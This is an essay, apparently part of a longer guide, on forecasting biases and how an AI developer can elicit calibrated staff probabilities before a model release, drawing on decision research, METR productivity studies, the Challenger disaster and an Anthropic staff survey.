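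Wording makes a large difference, so rewording questions may reduce errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. This fell to 31% when students first estimated the percentage of men over 55, and to 25% when they were asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. With both changes, 11% made the error. Rewording helped less with the Linda problem, where 56% of students still chose "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller" when asked to bet on the answer. Asking for counts helps most when there is a real group to count, and a single model release doesn't provide one.

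A questionnaire can at least ask about the category instead of the story. In the workshop's "Clever Users" scenario, suppose the product manager gives each step a chance, assuming the earlier steps happen: 70% for an on-trend model, 30% for a free program that runs many copies, 50% for that program doubling the number of finished projects, and 40% for a criminal group adopting it. The full story then has about a 4% chance. The category it illustrates, an ordinary model for which users quickly find new uses, can happen in many other ways, and the product manager put it at 20%. The question should define that category and leave out the students and the criminals.

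Stories also draw attention away from outcomes that can happen in many small ways. If a launch has 20 independent steps and each has a 97% chance of going well, the launch has only a 54% chance of going to plan. The 46% chance that something goes wrong is hard to capture in a vivid story, because no single failure is likely. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is possible, but "highly misleading" as the main way to estimate probabilities.

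### Imagining an event

Shortly before the American presidential election of 1976, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Those who had imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than those who had imagined Ford winning did. Carroll's 1978 article describes a similar result for a college football team's coming season. He favoured availability as the explanation, which is the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

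Imagining an event can also change what people do. In a study by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982), researchers visited homes in Arizona to talk about cable television. They told some residents about its advantages and asked others to imagine enjoying them. About 47% of those who imagined the advantages later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about them.

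Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, but it can have the opposite effect when the event is hard to picture. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who read about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Employees may therefore overestimate the risk of fraudulent emails, which are easy to picture, and underestimate the risk of a slow decline in the quality of unreviewed code.

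One remedy is to have people write down why they might be wrong. In a study by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980), people answered general-knowledge questions and stated how sure they were. Listing reasons against their answer improved their calibration, but listing reasons for it did not. In a release workshop, each pair could write two reasons why its own scenario might not happen before anyone gives a probability.

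It also helps to ask participants for probabilities before they write the stories. The private notes in the invented workshop contained none, so if the pair that wrote "Rush" later rates it as likely, the organiser can't tell whether they have good evidence or were swayed by spending the afternoon picturing it. Adding two probabilities to the notes, one for each axis, would take five minutes and show how far each person's estimates moved.

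### Splitting an event into parts

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. One group put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, at 22%, 18% and 33%, for a total of 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32%, while accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes, estimated separately, added up to 53%.

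Tversky and Koehler's explanation, called support theory, is that people compare the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each possibility:

judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for the alternative)

When a question lists the parts of an event, people think of evidence that the general description did not bring to mind, so their support for the event grows. Suppose an employee has 2 units of support for "serious misuse" and 8 for "no serious misuse", which gives a probability of 2 / (2 + 8), or 20%. If the question instead mentions fraud, hacking and other misuse, these might get 1.2, 1.3 and 0.5 units, for a total of 3. The probability then rises to 3 / (3 + 8), or 27%, although the employee has learned nothing new.

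People also underestimate possibilities that a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a final branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures in that branch. Another group saw the diagram with several major causes removed. They should have put about 47% of failures in the last branch, but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics made the same error.

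A developer that asks about five kinds of misuse in one release and two in the next could therefore see its staff's total estimate fall even though their beliefs haven't changed. The simplest protection is to use the same categories each time, ask for the total first and then check that the parts add up to it. Any category that matters to the decision needs its own line, because people won't reliably think of it when they estimate "other".

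### Anchors and narrow ranges

People's estimates also tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. This error is called anchoring. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

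The numbers in a release briefing are harder to ignore because some contain real information. The trend across five or six finished projects is evidence about the new model. The number of servers the company has rented is mainly evidence of what it planned for, and even the phrase "at least 12 projects" suggests that someone considers 12 plausible. The organiser can ask for a first estimate before showing any figure that isn't evidence about the model. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) tested another remedy on German car experts, who valued a used car after hearing a high or low price. Asking the experts why that price might be wrong reduced the gap between the two groups' valuations by about two-thirds.

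People give ranges that are too narrow, perhaps partly because they anchor on a best guess. In a 1969 study, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges that had a 98% chance of containing the true value. The ranges missed it about 40% of the time instead of 2%. After the students saw their results and tried again, their ranges still missed about 20% of the time.

Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) found that people give better ranges when they estimate the low end and the high end separately, because each question makes them think of different evidence. The four-step question described earlier uses the same idea. But neither wording removes the error, and staff who have seen only two previous releases have little basis for judging how unusual the next one could be. Scenario planners hope to correct this by describing futures outside the usual range.

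### Do scenarios improve forecasts?

Companies had used scenarios for decades before many researchers tested how scenarios affect judgement. Phadnis et al. (2017) found only three experiments on the question, all with students. Two of the experiments measured confidence, with opposite results.

One of the two was by Schoemaker, a decision researcher who had spent a long sabbatical with Shell's planners in the early 1980s. In 1993 he reported two experiments on how scenarios affect the ranges people give and two on whether people's beliefs are consistent. He found that scenarios could widen the ranges, and argued that they work by using one error to correct another. A vivid story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely than it should, which stretches a range that was too narrow. But the two errors need not be the same size, and someone whose range was already wide enough would end up less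 accurate.

Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) reached the opposite conclusion about confidence. Phadnis and colleagues tested experienced planners of freight infrastructure and found no consistent effect on confidence. But the planners' opinion of an investment changed with how well it fared in the scenario they had just used. After several scenarios they preferred flexible options, which is a useful finding for a company choosing between a partner trial and general release.

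In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes having political experts work through detailed scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% beforehand, but after the Canadian exercise the average expert's total was 158%. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. The scenarios most affected topic specialists whom Tetlock called foxes, people who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes are usually better forecasters, but here their open-mindedness made it easy for them to believe every story.

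Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made management students less prone to framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on how the options are described. It also improved their scores for decision quality. Neither measure tests whether the students' probabilities were well calibrated. Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal (2019) gave people records of past demand for products and asked them to forecast sales and decide how much to produce. Adding an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario could make the forecasts and decisions worse. Past sales are a good guide to next month's sales, so the scenarios may have distracted people from better evidence.

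*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest test. In the first year of Tetlock's forecasting project, people were randomly assigned to 45 minutes of training in scenarios, 45 minutes of training in probability, or no training. The table shows each group's average Brier score for forecasts in the first week after a question opened. These scores add the errors for every possible outcome and run from 0 to 2, so for a yes-or-no question they are twice as high as in the version described earlier.

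| How people worked | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In teams | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Over the whole year, scenario training improved accuracy, but probability training improved it more. Scenario training helped less consistently as questions neared their closing dates. In the last week, teams with scenario training scored 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.22 of untrained teams. The project dropped scenario training in its second year. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls the project's training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions.

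These results conflict partly because the tasks differed. Schoemaker's students gave ranges, so taking extreme outcomes more seriously could widen ranges that had been too narrow. Tetlock's experts gave probabilities for several outcomes that should have added up to 100%, and taking every outcome more seriously pushed the total above that. The number of scenarios probably matters too. Most people see that raising the chance of one of two outcomes lowers the chance of the other, but when there are six, it is easy to judge each one without adjusting the rest.

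The other difference is that Mellers and colleagues taught people not to give mutually exclusive outcomes a total probability above 100%. They also warned people against predicting too much change. Tetlock, who worked on both studies, had already seen what happens without that warning. No experiment appears to have varied the task, the number of scenarios and the addition rule together, so this explanation is plausible but untested. A developer can check the totals without waiting for such an experiment, because checking takes little effort.

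### A coherence check on four scenarios

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. When exactly one of four scenarios must happen, their probabilities have to add up to 100%. Suppose the customer manager in the invented company rates the workshop's scenarios one at a time and answers 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%. These answers are incoherent because they add up to 130%.

A bet shows why this is a mistake. At those probabilities, the customer manager should be willing to pay 40, 35, 30 and 25 cents for four tickets, each worth $1 if its scenario happens. Together the tickets cost $1.30, and exactly one of them will pay $1, so the customer manager loses 30 cents whichever scenario happens.

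The organiser can fix the total by dividing every answer by 1.3 or by subtracting 7.5 percentage points from each:

| Scenario | First answer | Divided by 1.3 | Minus 7.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Upgrade | 40% | 30.8% | 32.5% |
| Clever Users | 35% | 26.9% | 27.5% |
| Hidden Strength | 30% | 23.1% | 22.5% |
| Rush | 25% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Total | 130% | 100% | 100% |

Division keeps the ratios, so "Ordinary Upgrade" remains 1.6 times as likely as "Rush". It usually improves the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The score falls from 0.935 to 0.873 if "Rush" happens, but rises slightly, from 0.635 to 0.642, if "Ordinary Upgrade" happens. Subtraction improves the score by 0.0225 whichever scenario happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of answers, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. But subtraction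 can make small probabilities negative, so division is often more practical.

Neither calculation shows which answers were wrong. Suppose the customer manager would have said 40%, 35%, 15% and 10% before the workshop, and two vivid stories added 15 points each to the last two answers, "Hidden Strength" and "Rush". The sum of those two, which is the chance of a model far above trend, would rise from 25% to 55%. Dividing each answer by the new total of 130% brings that chance down only to 42%, and also lowers the first two answers, which the stories had not affected. If the release decision depends on whether the chance is above one-third, the rescaled numbers still lead to the wrong choice.

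Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% can't add a missing scenario. If the customer manager gives a 20% chance to the middling results that the workshop's matrix omits, the four scenarios should total only 80%. Coherent answers can also be badly calibrated. Someone who always answers 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% gives probabilities that total 100%, even if the 97% scenario often fails to happen.

It is therefore better to send the total back and ask the person to correct it. A form that shows a running total would do this automatically. The customer manager might realise that "Rush" seemed likely mainly because of the hospital story, and lower only that answer. The organiser should keep the first answers, note how each person changed them, and rescale only if someone doesn't reply. Each person's answers must be corrected before the organiser combines them, because the group average can look reasonable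 even when one colleague's answers total 160%.

David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested ways to improve intelligence analysts' probability estimates in a task with known answers. Training in a standard method for comparing hypotheses did not make the analysts more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's estimates to add up to 100%, and then combining them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. Part of that gain came from averaging, but the result is still good evidence for making the adjustment.

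### How developers misjudged their own speed

People can misjudge their own work as well as imagined futures. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks from their own projects. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Dubach (2026) puts the gap between belief and result at 39 percentage points.

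That trial is now out of date, because the developers used the tools of early 2025. METR started a larger one in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably underestimated the speedup. Many developers refused to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

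By 2026, AI probably did speed these developers up, but nobody knew by how much. People can misjudge the size of an effect and still have some idea where it will be largest, as these developers did. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

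The wording of a question strongly affects how much people think AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about the value of their work in three ways. The questions were how long they would have taken to produce equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. The median estimates of AI's effect on value were between 1.4 and 2 times, but the same people gave a median of 3 times when asked about speed.

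Speed and value differ because AI speeds up some unimportant tasks. With AI, a researcher may build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but would never have spent two days on it. METR therefore recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers instead of relying on employees' views of their own work. This recommendation is relevant to how Anthropic words its staff questionnaires.

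METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, possibly because they corrected, or overcorrected, for the 2025 result. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The survey can't measure the typical error because nobody timed the respondents' work. It also drew on volunteers, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

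In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because employees answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only 1.85 times faster. METR's estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled could therefore be right even if the employees' figure was accurate for some of their work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders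 can't fully check that estimate.

A company needs to keep separate records for separate kinds of question instead of applying a standard discount to every optimistic answer. The developers of 2025 were too optimistic about their own speed, but some forecasters were too cautious about the pace of AI research. thezvi points out that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

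Newer experiments avoid asking people to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, each using either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, randomly assigned. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered a single task and measured the gain over an older model instead of over no AI. That comparison suits a release, because staff usually judge a new model against the last one. A developer could ask employees to forecast the number of hours, then run the same comparison and know within days how far off they were.

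## What happens when everyone in the room has the same incentives

Averaging a group's answers can't remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction, and employees of an AI developer have several reasons to make such errors. They own shares in the same company, work towards the same launch date, answer to the same managers and watch the same demonstrations.

### Four sources of shared error

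A shared incentive is a reward or loss that affects all participants alike and pushes their answers in the same direction. For AI staff, the largest is usually equity. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic was aiming to go public at a $2 trillion valuation and had more than 2,500 employees. If one of them held $3 million in shares and a month's delay lowered the price by 5%, the delay would cost that person $150,000. Bonuses that depend on a launch date also give staff a reason to avoid delay.

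Staff who gain from a release have a reason to think the model is safe. Whether they overstate or understate its ability may depend on the question. A more capable model makes their shares more valuable, so they may overstate how much it speeds up their work. But if they are asked whether it has reached a capability threshold, they have a reason to understate its ability, because a "yes" could mean new safeguards and a delay. These biases probably arise because people look less hard for flaws in evidence that suits them, which they can do even in a private questionnaire. Lying is less likely, since it gains little when one answer among sixteen rarely changes a decision.

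Pressure from managers and peers pushes answers towards whatever the boss or the majority seems to believe. Near a launch date, that belief is usually that the launch should go ahead. In a company that prides itself on caution, worry may be the respectable opinion, so staff may overstate a danger. In both cases the answers move closer together, and the executive sees less disagreement than exists.

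People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to apply to an AI developer, which raises the average staff estimate of what the next model will do. Many of them also expect AI to be dangerous. Anthropic also selects for attitudes to money. Its interviewers have asked candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Chief executive Dario Amodei has reportedly doubted whether newer employees join for the right reasons. The interview question may filter out some people who care mostly about money, but candidates can learn the expected answer, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching.

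When the most worried employees resign, a survey can make staff look less worried even though nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 14 of 16 employees put the chance of serious harm from a release at 5% and the other two put it at 40%. The average is 9.4%, but if those two resign, the next survey will show 5%. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the dangers of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity this decade. Such statements show that pressure has not silenced everyone, and they are hard to attribute to a stake in the share price. A developer that wants to keep these views in its records could ask departing staff for a last forecast.

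Shared information can mislead even people with no stake. In the invented company, everyone knows that the new model finished two of its first three projects. All eight employees will expect too much if the testers began with easy projects, or too little if everyone has used the model only with basic software around it.

### How many independent judges?

The formula used earlier for correlated outcomes also applies to judges. Suppose n people estimate a quantity, such as the number of projects a model will finish. Each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

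(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

One of Anthropic's determinations drew on a survey of 16 employees. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, those 16 people are equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and if ρ is 0.2, they are equivalent to 4. Adding people soon helps very little, because the equivalent number of independent judges, m, can never exceed 1/ρ. The formula assumes that everyone's errors are equally large, that every pair has the same correlation and that all answers get equal weight. Nobody has published a value of ρ for an AI developer's staff, and estimating one would require a record of many resolved forecasts.

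The formula also assumes that the errors average out to zero over many questions. If everyone also has a constant bias b, the average squared error of the group's estimate is

b² + σ²/m

The number of judges affects only the second term. Suppose everyone overestimates by 3 projects, on top of a personal error of typically 4. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the group's average, in projects:

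| Judges | Independent errors | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 1,334 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

Even 1,334 independent judges would be wrong by 3 projects. If the bias is the same at every release, the organiser can learn its size from past forecasts and subtract it. That doesn't work for correlated errors that change from release to release, such as those from one misleading demonstration, or if the bias changes, as it might in the months before a share sale.

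The spread of the answers doesn't reveal either problem. With ρ at 0.5, the answers would typically lie only 2.8 projects from their own average, while each person's answer is typically 5 projects from the truth. An executive who treats the spread as a measure of uncertainty will be far too confident.

### Facts that only one person knows

Colleagues mostly discuss what everyone already knows, although they could make up for having the same information by telling one another what only they know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), students chose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points against four for each of the others, and every candidate had four bad points.

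Some groups of four received all the information, and 83% of them chose candidate A. In the other 38 groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Together, the four members still had all eight good points, and the experimenters had warned them that their colleagues might know different things. Only 18% of these groups chose A. After the discussion, members remembered more good points of the winning candidate, most of which they had all read beforehand.

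Stasser and Titus expected groups to exchange more information if their members began by disagreeing. They arranged for some groups to split between the two weaker candidates, but these groups did no better. Seven of the 38 groups chose A, the strongest candidate, and all seven happened to include at least two people who preferred A from the start. Across the whole experiment, 25 groups began with three members preferring one candidate and one preferring another, and the lone member's candidate never won.

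This result applies directly to the invented company, where only one engineer watched the model finish the database migration and only one analyst knows how fast fraudsters adopted the last model. Winquist and Larson (1998) found in *Information pooling* that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information its members discussed. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, drawing on a 2004 review, reports that people share more of what only they know if they are asked to recall relevant information before the meeting. Writing private notes in the workshop prompts this recall, and the facilitator can then begin the discussion with the facts that appear in only one note.

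It also seems to help if people believe a correct answer exists. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Garold Stasser and Dennis Stewart gave students a murder mystery and told some groups the clues were sufficient to solve it. Those groups found the culprit more often than groups that thought they were only making a judgement. A forecast question with resolution criteria has a correct answer, unlike a question such as "Are we comfortable with this launch?"

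### Groupthink and its critics

The psychologist Irving Janis argued in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that members of a close-knit group may want unanimity so much that they stop examining the alternatives. His main example was the failed American invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. President Kennedy's advisers approved a poor plan, and one of them, Arthur Schlesinger, later regretted keeping so quiet in the meetings. Janis contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis the following year, when Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that his advisers would speak freely.

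Janis chose his cases knowing how they had ended, which makes it easy to find flawed discussion behind the failures. Roderick Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam with newer records and argued that political calculation explained the decisions better than a wish for harmony. Experiments have also found little evidence that close-knit groups make worse decisions. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, groups whose leader encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more facts than groups whose leader stated a preference early. Whether the members knew one another made little difference. When Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had raters score historical cases, they found that poor procedures predicted groupthink but cohesion did not.

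The criticism is good news for a developer because asking an executive to keep quiet until staff have answered is easier than making the staff less friendly.

In "Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets" (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou used a model to show that people can share a delusion without any pressure to conform. People in the model work on a joint project, receive bad news, and can either face it or put it out of their minds. Facing it lets them make better choices but also makes them dread the future. Denial spreads when it harms other people, because a problem gets worse when colleagues ignore it, which makes the truth more painful for anyone who faces it.

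Suppose ignoring a worrying test result does an employee 20 units of harm by leading to worse personal choices. If colleagues respond to the result and repair the safeguards, facing it brings only 10 units of dread, so the employee faces it. If colleagues ignore it and launch anyway, the expected damage grows and the dread rises to 40, so the employee ignores it too. The same people can therefore settle into shared realism or shared denial. In Bénabou's model, denial also spreads from leaders to subordinates, whose prospects depend on what the leaders do.

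The model shows that collective denial is possible, but not how common it is. It also explains why a private questionnaire may fail, since people in denial would write the same answers in private. Making the problem easier to admit might help, for example by having a plan for a partner trial ready before the test results arrive.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals of a booster rocket. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". The company then approved the launch.

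In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss by then was 22% at the engineers' figure and 0.025% at the managers'.

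Estimates for the main engines also differed by employer and role. Managers again put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the company that built the engines put it at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The mean of the four estimates is about 1 in 220 and the geometric mean about 1 in 2,100. A decision-maker who saw only one of these averages would not have known that people with more at stake gave lower estimates. The independent engineer may still have been too pessimistic. No main engine destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights, although NASA kept improving the engines.

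Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure. The managers may have had a shared stake in assuring the government of success, to protect their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. These two problems need different remedies, and the estimates alone can't show which explanation was right.

He also described how NASA gradually relaxed its standards to keep to its launch schedule. American aviation rules counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. NASA came to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had failed. When hot gas had eroded a booster seal by a third of its radius, officials called this "a safety factor of three", although the designers had intended no erosion. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it sees the result of a safety test before deciding what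 counts as a failure.

### The gap between Anthropic's staff and the public

On 9–12 August 2026, Anthropic polled its staff on the future of AI, and 1,334 answered. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) compares their answers with those of 10,980 American adults. 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. NDTV reports that when the polling firm repeated the public survey in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%.

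These figures are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because groups with different information should disagree. Anthropic's staff use AI constantly, have larger budgets for it and can often try models that the public has not seen, as IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* points out. American workers also do more manual and service work, which AI will take over more slowly. Two groups can both be well calibrated and still give different answers, as Ada and Bram did in the earlier example.

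The percentages also exaggerate the difference in belief, because they measure how many people expect a discovery, not the average probability they assign to one. An employee who is 60% sure and one who is 99% sure both count as expecting a discovery. Suppose the probabilities in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and everyone above 50% says "yes". Average beliefs of 70% among staff and 46% among the public, a gap of 24 points, would then produce the reported 91% and 39%, a gap of 52 points.

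*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, notes that the public could answer "don't know" and staff could not. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public gave that answer, and the researchers left them out. If they had been included, the public's 39% would have been between 31% and 34%. Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees, so roughly half or more did not answer the survey, and those who did may have been the most enthusiastic.

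Using AI explains only part of the gap. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that American workers in computing, engineering and science who use AI regularly expect it to be able to do 40% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expect 75%. It also reports that staff and public largely agree on what AI can do today. About a quarter of each group thinks it can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a skilled professional. TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access explained the gap, the two groups would also disagree about the present. That is a fair point, but staff who have used each new model for months may have learned more about how fast AI is improving than about what it can do now. The poll can't separate this explanation from selection or a financial stake.

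A developer could better tell whether access to the model, selection, or a shared stake explains employees' expectations by asking the same question of employees who have used the new model, employees who have not, and outside testers who have. If the testers and the employees with access agree while employees without access expect less, access is probably the reason. If all employees agree and the testers expect less, selection or a shared stake becomes more likely.

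### Insiders' forecasting record

The best test of bias is whether forecasts came true, and recently insiders have done well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

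Company leaders' forecasts would have been more accurate with slightly longer timelines, but anyone who trusted outsiders instead because the leaders owned shares would have expected too little progress. For example, most forecasters expected AI to handle three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April.

Todd's comparison is limited because it covers one period in which AI improved unusually fast, when optimists would look skilled. Telling skill from optimism would require results from a slower period too. Outsiders were also not always so far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in its survey was almost exactly right on a hard mathematics test (40% against an actual 40.7%) but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Working in the field doesn't guarantee accuracy either.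 In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

Insiders' good forecasting record is also mostly about what AI can do, rather than its effects. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that they were right about how fast AI would improve, but asks where the growth and job losses are. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far. The median Anthropic employee's answers imply US economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, compared with 2.2% last year, and insiders' success at predicting test scores is little reason to believe that. Before a release, staff are probably the best people to ask what the model can do, but they have less of an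 advantage in predicting how millions of people will use it.

### Who to ask and who should see the answers

If managers can't see who gave each answer, staff have one less reason to try to please them. Delphi already hides participants' names from each other, but the organiser usually knows who wrote what, so the organiser should not report to anyone whose bonus depends on the launch. The executive can still receive each answer and the reasons for it, with the name removed. In a small group the reasons can reveal the writer, so the organiser may have to reword them and check the new wording with that person. Anonymity doesn't change what people sincerely believe, so the effects of selection, shared information and self-deception remain. The next section covers paying people for accuracy, which is meant to address their stake in the launch directly.

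Mixing roles lowers the correlation between people's errors. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a department and 0.1 between departments. Sixteen people from one department then provide about as much information as 1.9 independent judges, while four people from each of four departments provide as much as 4.3. Salespeople and lawyers see things that researchers miss, but mixing roles doesn't reduce bias caused by equity, because they all own shares in the same company.

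The developer also needs answers from people without equity. It should report them separately, because averaging 12 employees with 4 outsiders would leave three-quarters of the employees' bias in the result. If the two groups' answers differed widely, the executive would have reason to find out what each group knows. Including outsiders doesn't seem to stop colleagues from sharing what they know. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a crime to solve. When each member held different clues, groups of two acquaintances and a stranger did as well as groups in which everyone knew one another, and both did better than groups of strangers.

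Good outsiders are hard to find because they know less about the model than staff do unless they get real access, and a consultant who hopes for another contract also has a stake. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and these evaluators could answer the same questions as staff. AI forecasters are a cheaper addition. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, though in tests about a year ago they were much weaker on conditional ones, such as what will happen if the company chooses general release. AI forecasters own no shares, but their answers, like those of simulated panels, depend on the briefing they are given.

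Janis recommended giving someone the job of arguing against the group. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) found that groups of business students with an assigned critic made better recommendations than groups that aimed for agreement, although the groups that aimed for agreement enjoyed the work more. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people produced more and better ideas when someone sincerely disagreed with them than when someone was assigned to disagree. Colleagues can easily dismiss an objection when they know the speaker doesn't believe it.

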